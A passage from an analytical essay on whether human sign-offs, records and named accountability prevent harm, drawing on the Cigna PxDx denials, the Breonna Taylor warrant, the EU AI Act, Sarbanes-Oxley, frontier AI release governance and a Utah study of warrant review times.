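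The same order shows that records can also protect a company. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter, and that the company had no such letters for three of the plaintiffs. The three had no contrary evidence, and the judge dismissed their claims about the use of PxDx. He also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

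The case remains undecided. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and two named plaintiffs remained. The trial, which may decide whether the practice was lawful, was set for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the reporting.

### The Breonna Taylor affidavit

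On March 13, 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home while carrying out a search warrant. The judge who approved the warrant reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, *Unwarranted Warrants?*, 2025). If so, the judge can't have examined any of them for long, but the police still had to put their grounds in writing and swear to them to get the signature.

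According to the indictment described in the ABA Journal, Detective Joshua Jaynes swore to the affidavit and Sergeant Kyle Meany approved it, both knowing that it contained false, misleading and outdated information. The clearest example was the claim that a US postal inspector had verified that a drug suspect was receiving packages at Taylor's home.

Another detective, Kelly Goodlett, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to falsify the affidavit and to cover up the falsehood. According to the Justice Department's *Former Louisville, Kentucky, Police Detective Pleads Guilty to a Federal Crime*, she admitted that she knew the claim about the packages was false, because a colleague had told her "there's nothing there", and that she knew of no evidence that the suspect had visited the home in several weeks.

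On May 16, 2020, news outlets reported that the postal inspector had denied the claim. The next day, an investigator asked to meet Goodlett's colleague. Goodlett admitted that she and the colleague met in a garage that night and agreed on a cover story, which she then told investigators.

The claim was useful to investigators because it was specific. If the police had written only that the home was connected with drug dealing, journalists would have had trouble disproving it. Because the claim named an agency, journalists could check it by asking that agency, and the judge could have done the same before the raid. The warrant procedure had produced good evidence of a lie, but nobody used it in time to prevent the search.

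Even so, most of the prosecution failed. Louisville Public Media's *Ex-LMPD officers won't face some charges tied to Breonna Taylor search warrant* (2024) reports that Judge Charles Simpson dismissed the charges against Jaynes and Meany that carried a possible life sentence, because he did not consider the warrant the actual cause of Taylor's death. Prosecutors tried again with a new indictment. According to the AP, judges twice reduced a felony charge against each man to a misdemeanour for lack of a direct link between the false information and the death. Lovan's *Judge dismisses charges against two ex-Louisville police officers in Breonna Taylor case* (2026) reports that Simpson dismissed the remaining charges on March 27, 2026, at the prosecutors' request. LEX 18 adds that he did so with prejudice, so prosecutors can't bring the same charges again.

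No court convicted Jaynes or Meany of falsifying the affidavit. Goodlett's guilty plea stood, and LPM News (2026) reported in March that her sentencing was scheduled for July 29. She faced up to five years in prison.

The outcome shows a limit on what a record can prove. The affidavit and the postal inspector's denial were good evidence that a statement was false, but they could not prove that it caused the death, and the most serious charges depended on that link. They also provided little evidence against the judge, who made no factual claim about packages by signing.

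The affair contributed to wider changes. De Figueiredo and colleagues note that the city and the state restricted "no-knock" warrants, which let police enter without announcing themselves. A federal investigation of the Louisville police also found systematic problems with search warrants that lacked probable cause, the legal standard for a search.

### Who reads the record

In all three cases, the record helped only after people had suffered harm, and only because someone obtained and read it. Lawsuits brought out the truth about the foreclosure affidavits. Reporters needed internal documents and former employees to expose the Cigna denials, and the falsehood in the Taylor affidavit came out after the press learned of the inspector's denial. These cases became known because someone investigated, so they show that a record can help, but not how many revealing records nobody has opened.

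Any estimate of a record's value should therefore include the chance that someone reads it. If an investigation would prevent 10 million in future harm, but there is only a 1% chance that anyone obtains the record, reads it and acts on it, the record is worth 100,000. If a regulator regularly examines a sample of records and raises that chance to 20%, the record is worth 2 million. This value is the record's contribution to *B*, the combined benefits of a checkpoint other than catching errors.

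Digital records can make sign-offs much easier to study. For a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings. De Figueiredo and colleagues used timestamps from Utah's electronic warrant system to study more than 33,000 applications. Judges took a median of three minutes, and they opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within a minute. A minute may be enough for some short applications, but after accounting for length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges had approved many warrants without reading them carefully, without reading them in full, or both.

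The timestamps were useful because the researchers could get them. Cigna's scorecards contained similar evidence, but patients couldn't see them. Randall Rentsch, one of the two remaining plaintiffs, received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but he says he learned what that meant only from ProPublica's article, five years after the denial. Cigna argued that he had sued too late, because his plan allowed only three years.

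### Records of reviews that never happened

Critics can object that an approval given without a review is worse than no record, because it leads people to believe that a review took place. A judge who receives an affidavit assumes that the signer knows the facts, and a patient who receives an insurer's denial letter signed by a doctor assumes that a doctor considered the case. The patient may then pay a bill that the insurer should have covered.

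The Cigna case strengthens this objection. The company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials in those two months would have gone unchallenged. The doctor's signature was probably not the main reason, since many people won't fight over a few hundred dollars, but it can't have encouraged them to appeal. The harm also started long before the benefit, because each misleading letter could do harm as soon as it arrived, and Cigna had used the system for more than a decade when reporters exposed it.

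In the foreclosure and Taylor cases, by contrast, the false record gave investigators something to prosecute. Whether a misleading record eventually helps depends largely on whether someone made a testable claim in it. The worst kind implies a review without stating anything specific. An example is a database field that automatically fills with "human reviewed" whenever someone clicks. It reassures everyone who sees it, but an investigator can prove very little with it.

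Better records reduce the problem. A system can automatically store what it displayed, which files the reviewer opened and how long they stayed open, which makes it easier to spot approvals given with little or no review. Reviewers can still leave a file open while they do something else. Requiring written reasons also helps, but people can paste the same sentence every time or have an AI model write a plausible one. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of the reasons with the facts, which may also discourage people from approving without looking.

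### Logs and two-person checks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires automatic records and, for one sensitive use, a check by two people. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require the providers that supply these systems and the deployers that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

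The two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A large exception covers policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the rule as disproportionate.

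For these systems, Article 12 also requires a record of at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator could use this to reconstruct a wrongful identification and find the two people who confirmed it. But the record need not include their reasons or how long each looked at the match. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, suggest that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically, so the record could be complete even if neither person had examined the match.

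A second verifier helps more if they check independently of the first. Suppose each verifier catches 13.6% of false matches, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. Together they catch about 25% if their mistakes are independent, but still only 13.6% if the second simply trusts the first. Logging the time and result of each check would help an auditor tell which is happening, especially if the second verifier always confirmed one second after the first.

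The Act originally set these duties to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest for this class of system. Deployers therefore need to check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

The six-month minimum can be too short, judging by the earlier cases. Logs kept for six months would still have existed when the press exposed the false claim about Taylor's packages, about two months after her death. But Rentsch learned the significance of his denial after five years, and a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them long before then.

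## Making a named person answerable

Named accountability means that an identified person must answer for a decision and that someone has the power to sanction them. For example, after a wrongful identification, the logs that the EU AI Act requires can show which two people confirmed the match. If those two know beforehand that they will have to defend their decision, and could lose money or a job if they can't, they have a reason to check the match more carefully.

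Answerability is easily confused with causal responsibility, legal liability and blame, but a failure at the British bank TSB shows how they differ. In April 2018, TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, as many people at TSB and its supplier had. Legal liability is a duty to pay or accept punishment under the law, and it fell mainly on the bank, which regulators fined £48.65 million. Blame is other people's judgement that someone did wrong. Members of Parliament directed much of it at the chief executive, Paul Pester, who stepped down that September. But before the move, British rules had made the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, personally answerable for his area. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620.

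### The argument from answerability

The case for naming a signer rests on four premises:

1. Other people can identify the signer.
2. The signer expects to answer for the decision and sees a real chance of a sanction.
3. The signer can change the outcome.
4. Someone in that position takes more care, or demands better work from others.

If all four hold, fewer faulty items get through, even if the signer rarely catches one at the moment of signing.

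Identification is the easiest to secure, because any decent audit trail provides it. It means less as more people sign a form, since each of eight signers can assume that the other seven checked.

A person who can be identified may still expect no consequences. Cigna's medical directors signed their denial letters but had little to fear, because few patients were likely to appeal. Ordinary robo-signers put their names to sworn statements, but their employers paid the penalties.

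A rough calculation shows how large a sanction has to be. Suppose a careful review would find every fault but takes $10 worth of the reviewer's time, 2% of items are faulty, and investigators trace 1% of missed faults back to the reviewer. Skipping a review then carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a sanction, so a purely self-interested reviewer will read the item only if the sanction exceeds $50,000. If investigators trace 20%, $2,500 is enough. Few employers can fine a clerk $50,000, but many could investigate missed faults more often.

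To change the outcome, a signer needs the same time, information, skill and authority that a substantive review requires. A signer who lacks them can only refuse everything or sign and hope nothing goes wrong. Making that person answerable adds fear but little safety, unless they can use their position to demand more time or better information.

### Signing without a sanction

Some governments hoped that a signature alone would make people more honest by reminding them of their own standards. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues tested the idea again in six studies with 5,794 people and found no effect (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). Shu and her four colleagues all took part. In the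 closest repeat of the first experiment, 1,235 people reported their own performance on a paid puzzle task. The claims of those who signed at the top and those who signed at the bottom differed by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 in the original, which had 101 participants.

The 2012 paper also included a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more. This looked like honesty, because lower mileage usually means a lower premium. But their earlier odometer readings were about 15,000 miles lower on average, a gap that random assignment should have prevented. Outside researchers later found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021, according to a note by one of its authors on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers comment on their joint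 papers.

These failures mostly come from studies that compared two places for the same signature, so they don't settle whether signing is better than not signing. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath. Their 21,506 British and American participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their income and paid a 35% tax on whatever they reported. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of income reported, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

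In the preprint *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, participants reported 82.3% of their income on average without an oath and 86.2% with one. The most effective oath promised honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" and cut the proportion of people who underreported from 31.3% to 18.5%. A vaguer promise of honest information "in this study" did less, but no other oath beat it by a statistically significant margin, so the advantage of a specific oath is only suggestive. Retyping the oath worked about as well as ticking a box, which suggests that making a sign-off more laborious doesn't by itself make it more honest.

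Other oath experiments also point to modest effects. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, oaths reduced dishonesty by 0.13 standard deviations, while a commitment to another individual had no effect. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering future managers a truth-telling oath cut dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both. This is discouraging for product approvals, because a manager who signs off a launch without reading the test results probably believes the launch is good for everyone.

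The oath in the online tax game also differs from named accountability because the players did not have to explain their reports to anyone afterwards. At most, these studies support careful wording for a sign-off that would exist anyway.

### Answering for work with an automated aid

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested whether answerability helps by telling only some people doing a simulated flying task that they would be held to account. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a version of the task without that pressure. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, and half of them had a computer aid that flagged the events but missed six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by instruments that the students knew to be accurate,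 and they followed an average of 3.92 of these. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This result is the most direct evidence that answerability makes people check a machine's work. It also draws attention to what people answer for, which in the case of Cigna's scorecards was the doctors' speed.

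The result did not clearly carry over to professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Unlike students in a laboratory, who start with almost nothing at stake, pilots answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's demand may have added little to the accountability they already felt.

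There is little research on this. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the 2000 experiment and one from 2017 as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people. That older research still suggests when answerability helps. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed it in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people examine their own thinking most critically when they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose views they don't know. People who find out afterwards tend to defend what they have already done. A manager who openly wants the product shipped is therefore a poor audience for the person signing off on its safety.

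### Executives who certify

Most checkpoints that matter to the public are in companies, where the person who signs can't inspect everything. The best-known example comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

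No chief executive can recheck a large company's accounts. If the signature works, it works because the executive makes other people check, and the benefit appears before the document reaches the executive's desk. Let *p*₀ be the share of faulty items before someone becomes answerable and *p*₁ the share afterwards. With *c* as the catch rate at the checkpoint and *H* as the harm a faulty item does, the extra harm prevented per item is

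(*p*₀ − *p*₁)(1 − *c*)*H*.

Suppose an answerable executive's demands reduce the chance of a seriously faulty product from 5% to 4%. The final sign-off catches 10% of faults, and each fault that gets through costs 100 million. Reducing the fault rate saves an average of 900,000 per product, while catching faults at sign-off saves only 500,000 even at the original rate. An executive who catches very few faults can therefore still do a lot of good, provided the staff below have the time and skill to respond.

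Evidence on whether this happened under Sarbanes-Oxley is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys, in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), found that after the law passed, American companies did less to improve their reported profits through accounting estimates but more through real business choices, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. This is what one would expect if executives became careful about what they had to certify and moved the manipulation elsewhere. But the study can't isolate the effect of the signature, because the law also tightened audits and created a new regulator for auditors, and the scandals had frightened companies.

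The Securities and Exchange Commission provided a cleaner test when it ordered executives of the largest American companies to certify their recent accounts by August 14, 2002. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found that investors barely reacted. Apparently they learned little from the signatures. This is evidence against certification as a signal to outsiders, but it doesn't show whether executives took more care.

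The threat of prison has proved hard to carry out. In 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth and the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy maintained that subordinates had hidden it from him. A certificate limited to what the signer knows gives the signer an incentive not to find out about fraud.

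Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, deals with that problem more directly. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager by showing that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Ignorance is then a poor defence, because finding out may have been one of those steps. The regulator faulted Abarca for not making sure that TSB had properly assessed whether its supplier was ready. The argument from answerability predicts that a named person will demand better work from others, and the regulator punished Abarca for failing to do that.

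The regime's effect on bank safety is harder to establish. In the regulator's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms that responded to its survey said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to please their supervisor, and the survey had no comparison group. The survey suggests that managers noticed they were answerable, but it does not estimate how many failures this prevented.

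### When the name protects someone else

Naming a person can also make a system less safe. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system often protects the technology's reputation instead, by taking the blame for a failure they barely controlled. Elish and Tim Hwang had earlier called a person in this position a "liability sponge". Crootof and colleagues distinguish a liability sponge, who takes responsibility without having had any real power over the outcome, from a moral crumple zone, who does so in a way that shields somebody else, such as the people who designed or bought the system.

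Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered. The operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started it, and its designers had left the operators to infer a reading that the automated system received directly.

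Elish also discusses a more recent case that is closer to current AI. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the factory-fitted automatic braking whenever the car was driving itself. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. The driver had been looking down shortly before the crash, so she was partly to blame. But the people who had disabled the braking could also have prevented the death, and their names rarely appeared in the coverage.

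Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while showing its operators an error message that implied no dose had been delivered. Press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public, and because the operators could not see the malfunction themselves.

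A permission prompt gives a person a visible chance to say no, which the Therac-25 operators never had. After an accident, the company can point to the click that approved the action. So a checkpoint without real review may protect the company well in the inquiry that follows, even if it does little to prevent the accident.

Shifting blame to the signer is unfair, and it can also make accidents more likely. Suppose a company could spend 1 million on a fix that makes a serious accident one percentage point less likely. If the accident would cost the company 200 million in fines, damages and lost customers, the fix saves it 2 million on average, which is more than the fix costs. Now suppose a named operator would draw enough of the blame to reduce the company's loss to 80 million. The fix then saves only 800,000, so the company has a financial reason to skip it. The operator is frightened but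 can't install the fix. In this case, naming a signer makes an accident more likely, and the accountability term in *B* is negative.

### Naming the person with authority

Defenders of named accountability can accept all of this and reply that the system named the wrong person. The right person to name is whoever could have delayed the launch, paid for the extra test or changed the design, even though the last person to click is easy to find. Elish grants that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society for what it does.

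An engineer who has already approved 50 of an AI agent's commands that day might approve one that deletes a live database. The engineer could have refused the command, but a manager decided to give the agent access to the database and whether the backups would survive a deletion. Naming the manager as answerable for those decisions, which matter most, gives the manager a reason to make them carefully. The engineer is still answerable for what an engineer can control, such as approving a command that was plainly outside the task.

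The reply is persuasive, but it is hard to put into practice. Senior people are further from the facts, which made Scrushy's defence possible. They can also pass the risk down again. A chief executive who must sign a certificate can require every department head to sign a smaller one first. The system works as intended if these smaller certificates make department heads report problems, but not if they only give the chief executive more people to blame.

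A regulator can tell which signers are accountable by asking what each could have done about a fault. Signers should be listed as accountable only if they could have delayed the work, obtained the facts or raised the matter with someone who could. By that standard, many people who approve the outputs of automated systems today are witnesses, and their managers are accountable.

### Who signs for a frontier model

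The person with authority to release a frontier AI model is fairly easy to identify. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework assigned the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, after advice from an internal safety group. Under Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and shared it with the board. Google DeepMind's framework that year referred to corporate governance bodies but did not specify an officer.

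These arrangements satisfy the premises about identification and control better than most checkpoints do, but they are weaker on the expectation of a sanction. A chief executive who approves a release under a company policy attests that the model meets standards the company wrote and can change, and answers mainly to a board. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for reasons other than a particular release, and he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A chief executive has little reason to fear dismissal by a board that can't make it last.

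The law could supply the missing sanction, but so far it has aimed at companies. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires any individual to certify that a model is safe to release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the company pays. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 53 minutes. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred certain dangerous releases and imposed transparency and reporting duties. It also required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but it didn't require those staff to vouch for anything. Illinois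 has since passed a law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The federal proposals are stricter but follow the same pattern. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and none of the duties it describes is a certification by a named executive. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version relied on audits, incident reports and published information about each model, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when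 their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. It would also let the government require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could include sign-offs.

All three bills would give the government power to block dangerous models, so a refusal could come from an official outside the company who doesn't profit from the launch. But a developer whose model causes harm after the government approved it will point to the approval, just as a company points to an operator's click. SAFE's liability rule guards against this by keeping the developer responsible for what its model does.

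California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to submit an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An earlier draft put the statement under penalty of perjury, but lawmakers removed that penalty before the final vote. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the 2025 bills dropped some of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, such as liability for developers.

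If lawmakers return to the idea, the wording will matter a great deal. Nobody can honestly swear that a frontier model is safe, so a certificate to that effect would either stop every release or become a formality. An executive can swear to narrower facts:

- The company ran the listed tests on the version it is releasing.
- The published report includes every serious failure that the tests found.
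- The safeguards described in the report are switched on.
- The executive has read the safety team's unresolved objections, which are attached.

An investigator could prove any of these false, and each would give the executive a reason to question staff some weeks before the launch. The penalty would also have to cover an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether they were true. Otherwise executives could benefit from ignorance, as Scrushy did. The law would also have to specify who signs, or a developer could comply by appointing a release officer who signs for every model and has no power to stop a launch.

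## Whether a sign-off deters deliberate misuse

Unlike people who make honest mistakes, people who misuse a system on purpose plan how to get past a reviewer. A police officer who wants to search a house without good grounds knows beforehand that a judge has to approve the search, and an employee who wants an AI agent to falsify a tax return usually knows whether anyone will check the return. They can give up the idea, disguise the request, wait for a more lenient reviewer, or talk the reviewer into helping.

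The number of refusals can be a misleading measure of how much misuse a checkpoint prevents. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands that were meant to be obvious. A wrongdoer would make the command look ordinary, so the catch rate for deliberate misuse is probably lower. But someone who gives up the idea never submits anything to refuse, so a checkpoint with no refusals all year may have prevented a lot of misuse or none.

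A sign-off also can't deter the person who gives it from misuse unless someone else might see the record. Most permission prompts for AI agents have this weakness, because the user who approves the command also asked for the work.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated offending as a calculation. Let *G* be what a wrongdoer gains, *D* the chance of detection and punishment, and *S* the size of the penalty. The threat deters a purely self-interested person if

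*G* < *DS*.

For example, an employee who could gain 100,000 by selling customer data, and who would face a penalty worth 1 million if caught, can expect to profit if the chance of detection is below 10%. At 5%, the expected penalty is 50,000, so the employee sells. The company then adds a sign-off whose record would raise detection to 15% if someone read every record. That would raise the expected penalty to 150,000 and deter the sale. But if someone reads only one record in ten, the sign-off adds one percentage point instead of ten. Detection reaches 6%, the expected penalty is 60,000, and the employee still sells. The company would have to read more than half the records to deter this employee.

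The extra percentage point deters anyone who stands to gain between 50,000 and 60,000, but it has no effect on the people with the most to gain.

A reviewer can also deter misuse by refusing requests, since a refused request yields nothing. If the reviewer stops a share *c* of attempts, the expected gain falls to (1 − *c*)*G*. With detection at 5%, the reviewer would have to stop more than half of all attempts to deter the employee by refusal alone. A reviewer who stops 13.6% reduces the expected gain only to 86,400. If a refusal has no consequences for the employee, even this small reduction overstates the effect, because the employee can try again. Two independent reviews at that rate would both stop the request less than 2% of the time.

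These calculations depend on what the employee believes. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed the research on crime and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. A checkpoint that only looks strict might therefore deter people at first, but the effect can wear off. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 70% chance that the company catches 15% of data thieves and a 30% chance that it catches 5%. The average is 12%, which is enough to deter. If the employee then learns of ten thefts that nobody caught, the average falls to 9.3%, and selling the data pays again.

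### The Utah warrant study

De Figueiredo and colleagues found that Utah judges spend a median of three minutes on a search warrant. Their work is the best large body of evidence on whether a quick approval still influences what people submit.

Their data cover 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. These percentages leave out applications that officers withdrew before the judge decided. In a review of the study for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, Maximo Langer points out that including the withdrawn applications lowers the rates to 90% and 97%.

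Judges spent a median of almost seven minutes on applications they refused and less than three on those they approved. In principle, refusals could be quicker, because one missing element is enough to reject an application, while approval requires all of them. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only if something looks wrong.

The length of an affidavit had almost no correlation with the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, De Figueiredo said this "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading". After the researchers accounted for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, each additional 600 words added about a minute. Adults typically read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, so 600 is skimming speed. The researchers conclude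 that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

### Two explanations for a 98% approval rate

The researchers suggest that officers may rarely submit weak applications, that judges may miss the weak ones, or both. The first explanation would be upstream filtering if officers hold back weak applications because they expect a judge to review them.

Approval rates alone can't show whether review deters groundless searches. Suppose police in each of two states want to carry out 1,000 searches, of which 200 lack proper grounds. In the first state, officers expect judges to review applications carefully, so they drop 180 of the 200. Judges refuse the other 20 and approve the remaining 800 applications, so the approval rate is 97.6% and no groundless searches take place. In the second state, officers submit all 1,000 applications and judges refuse only 20 of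 the groundless ones. The approval rate is 98%, but 180 groundless searches go ahead.

Officers and prosecutors probably filter out some weak warrant applications before a judge rules on them. A refusal delays officers, and a court may later throw out evidence from a bad search, so they have reason to write applications that a judge can easily approve. In some districts, a prosecutor commonly checks the application first, and officers withdrew about 4% of first submissions before a judge decided.

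The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications, the closest they came to measuring how many bad ones get through. They found several with very thin grounds or none. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would prove. But if officers had been sending large numbers of groundless requests to careless judges, a random sample should have contained far more than several.

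This is encouraging, but it can't show that the judges are the reason officers write sound applications. Officers may do so because of their training or honesty, and perhaps would even if a clerk stamped the forms. A reader also can't detect a well-written lie from the affidavit alone. The Taylor affidavit, which made a false claim about a postal inspector, would have looked better on paper than many truthful ones.

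Judges also miss faults. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time raid supported by nearly 2,700 words of detailed argument. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant named neither an owner nor a place, so taken literally, it let police seize any phone of that description. The error was probably harmless, but a careful reader would have noticed it.

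Differences between judges support the same conclusion. Some approved nearly every application, while others approved less than 80%. Since most judges refuse at least 4% or 5% of applications, those who refuse none are probably approving some bad ones, unless they happen to get better applications.

### Officers who wait for another judge

Several Utah officers told the researchers that they had a strong sense of which judges to avoid and often held an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. The researchers also mention strong statistical signs of this "judge shopping" around shift changes, but leave the full analysis for later work.

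This is the best evidence in the study that a checkpoint changes behaviour before anyone submits a request. Officers wouldn't bother to wait if they thought every judge approved everything. But it is poor evidence of deterrence, because the officers delayed their requests instead of dropping them. In four of Utah's eight districts, judges' shifts last a week and generally change on Monday morning, so a strict judge may only postpone a weak application for a few days.

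Because of judge shopping, reviewers can also give less protection than their average strictness suggests. Imagine two judges who alternate weeks. One stops 60% of groundless applications and the other stops 10%. If applications arrive at random, the judges stop 35% between them. If officers save the groundless ones for the lenient judge, they stop only 10%. Making the strict judge stricter wouldn't change that, but assigning applications unpredictably would restore the 35%.

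Experimental evidence supports making reviewers unpredictable. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink had people play a bribery game with either the same partner throughout or a new one each round. Rotation significantly reduced bribes because the players could not build a relationship.

Utah's officers can also resubmit applications, and one application was submitted seventeen times. Of the applications that a judge refused or an officer withdrew the first time, about 70% were eventually approved. Many of these were probably better when resubmitted, which is a benefit of the refusal. Others may have been just as weak but better worded.

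Officers also face little risk later on. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania, in which defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69% of cases. Judges seldom find out whether the searches they approved turned anything up, so they can't easily learn which officers to distrust. In the deterrence condition, both *D* and *S* look small for an officer who exaggerates. The warrant requirement probably discourages careless overreach more than deliberate lying, because a judge might spot careless overreach and an officer gains little from it.

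### The judges' reply

The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said its own data show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. It also said that it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the methods almost a year before publication, and that the researchers chose not to make its suggested corrections.

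The 12-minute and three-minute figures don't necessarily conflict. KSL called the researchers' three-minute figure an average, but it is a median, the time that half of all reviews fall below. If a judge spends three minutes on each of nine warrants and 93 minutes on a tenth, the median is three minutes and the average is 12. The study's average was nine minutes without the 17 longest reviews, each over 60 hours, and almost 23 minutes with them. Nobody spends 60 hours reading a warrant, so the longest times mostly reflect judges opening a file and then doing something else.

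The study's figures are an upper limit on reading time, because the clock runs from when the judge opens the application until the decision. The judges could answer the study more effectively by publishing their own median and the specific errors they say they found, but the statement KSL quotes includes neither. Until they do, the study's median is the better guide to how a typical application is handled, though an error in the underlying timestamps would undermine it.

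A longer median review time would show that judges read more, but it still wouldn't show how many bad searches officers decided against, which is the main question.

### Delegating dishonesty to machines

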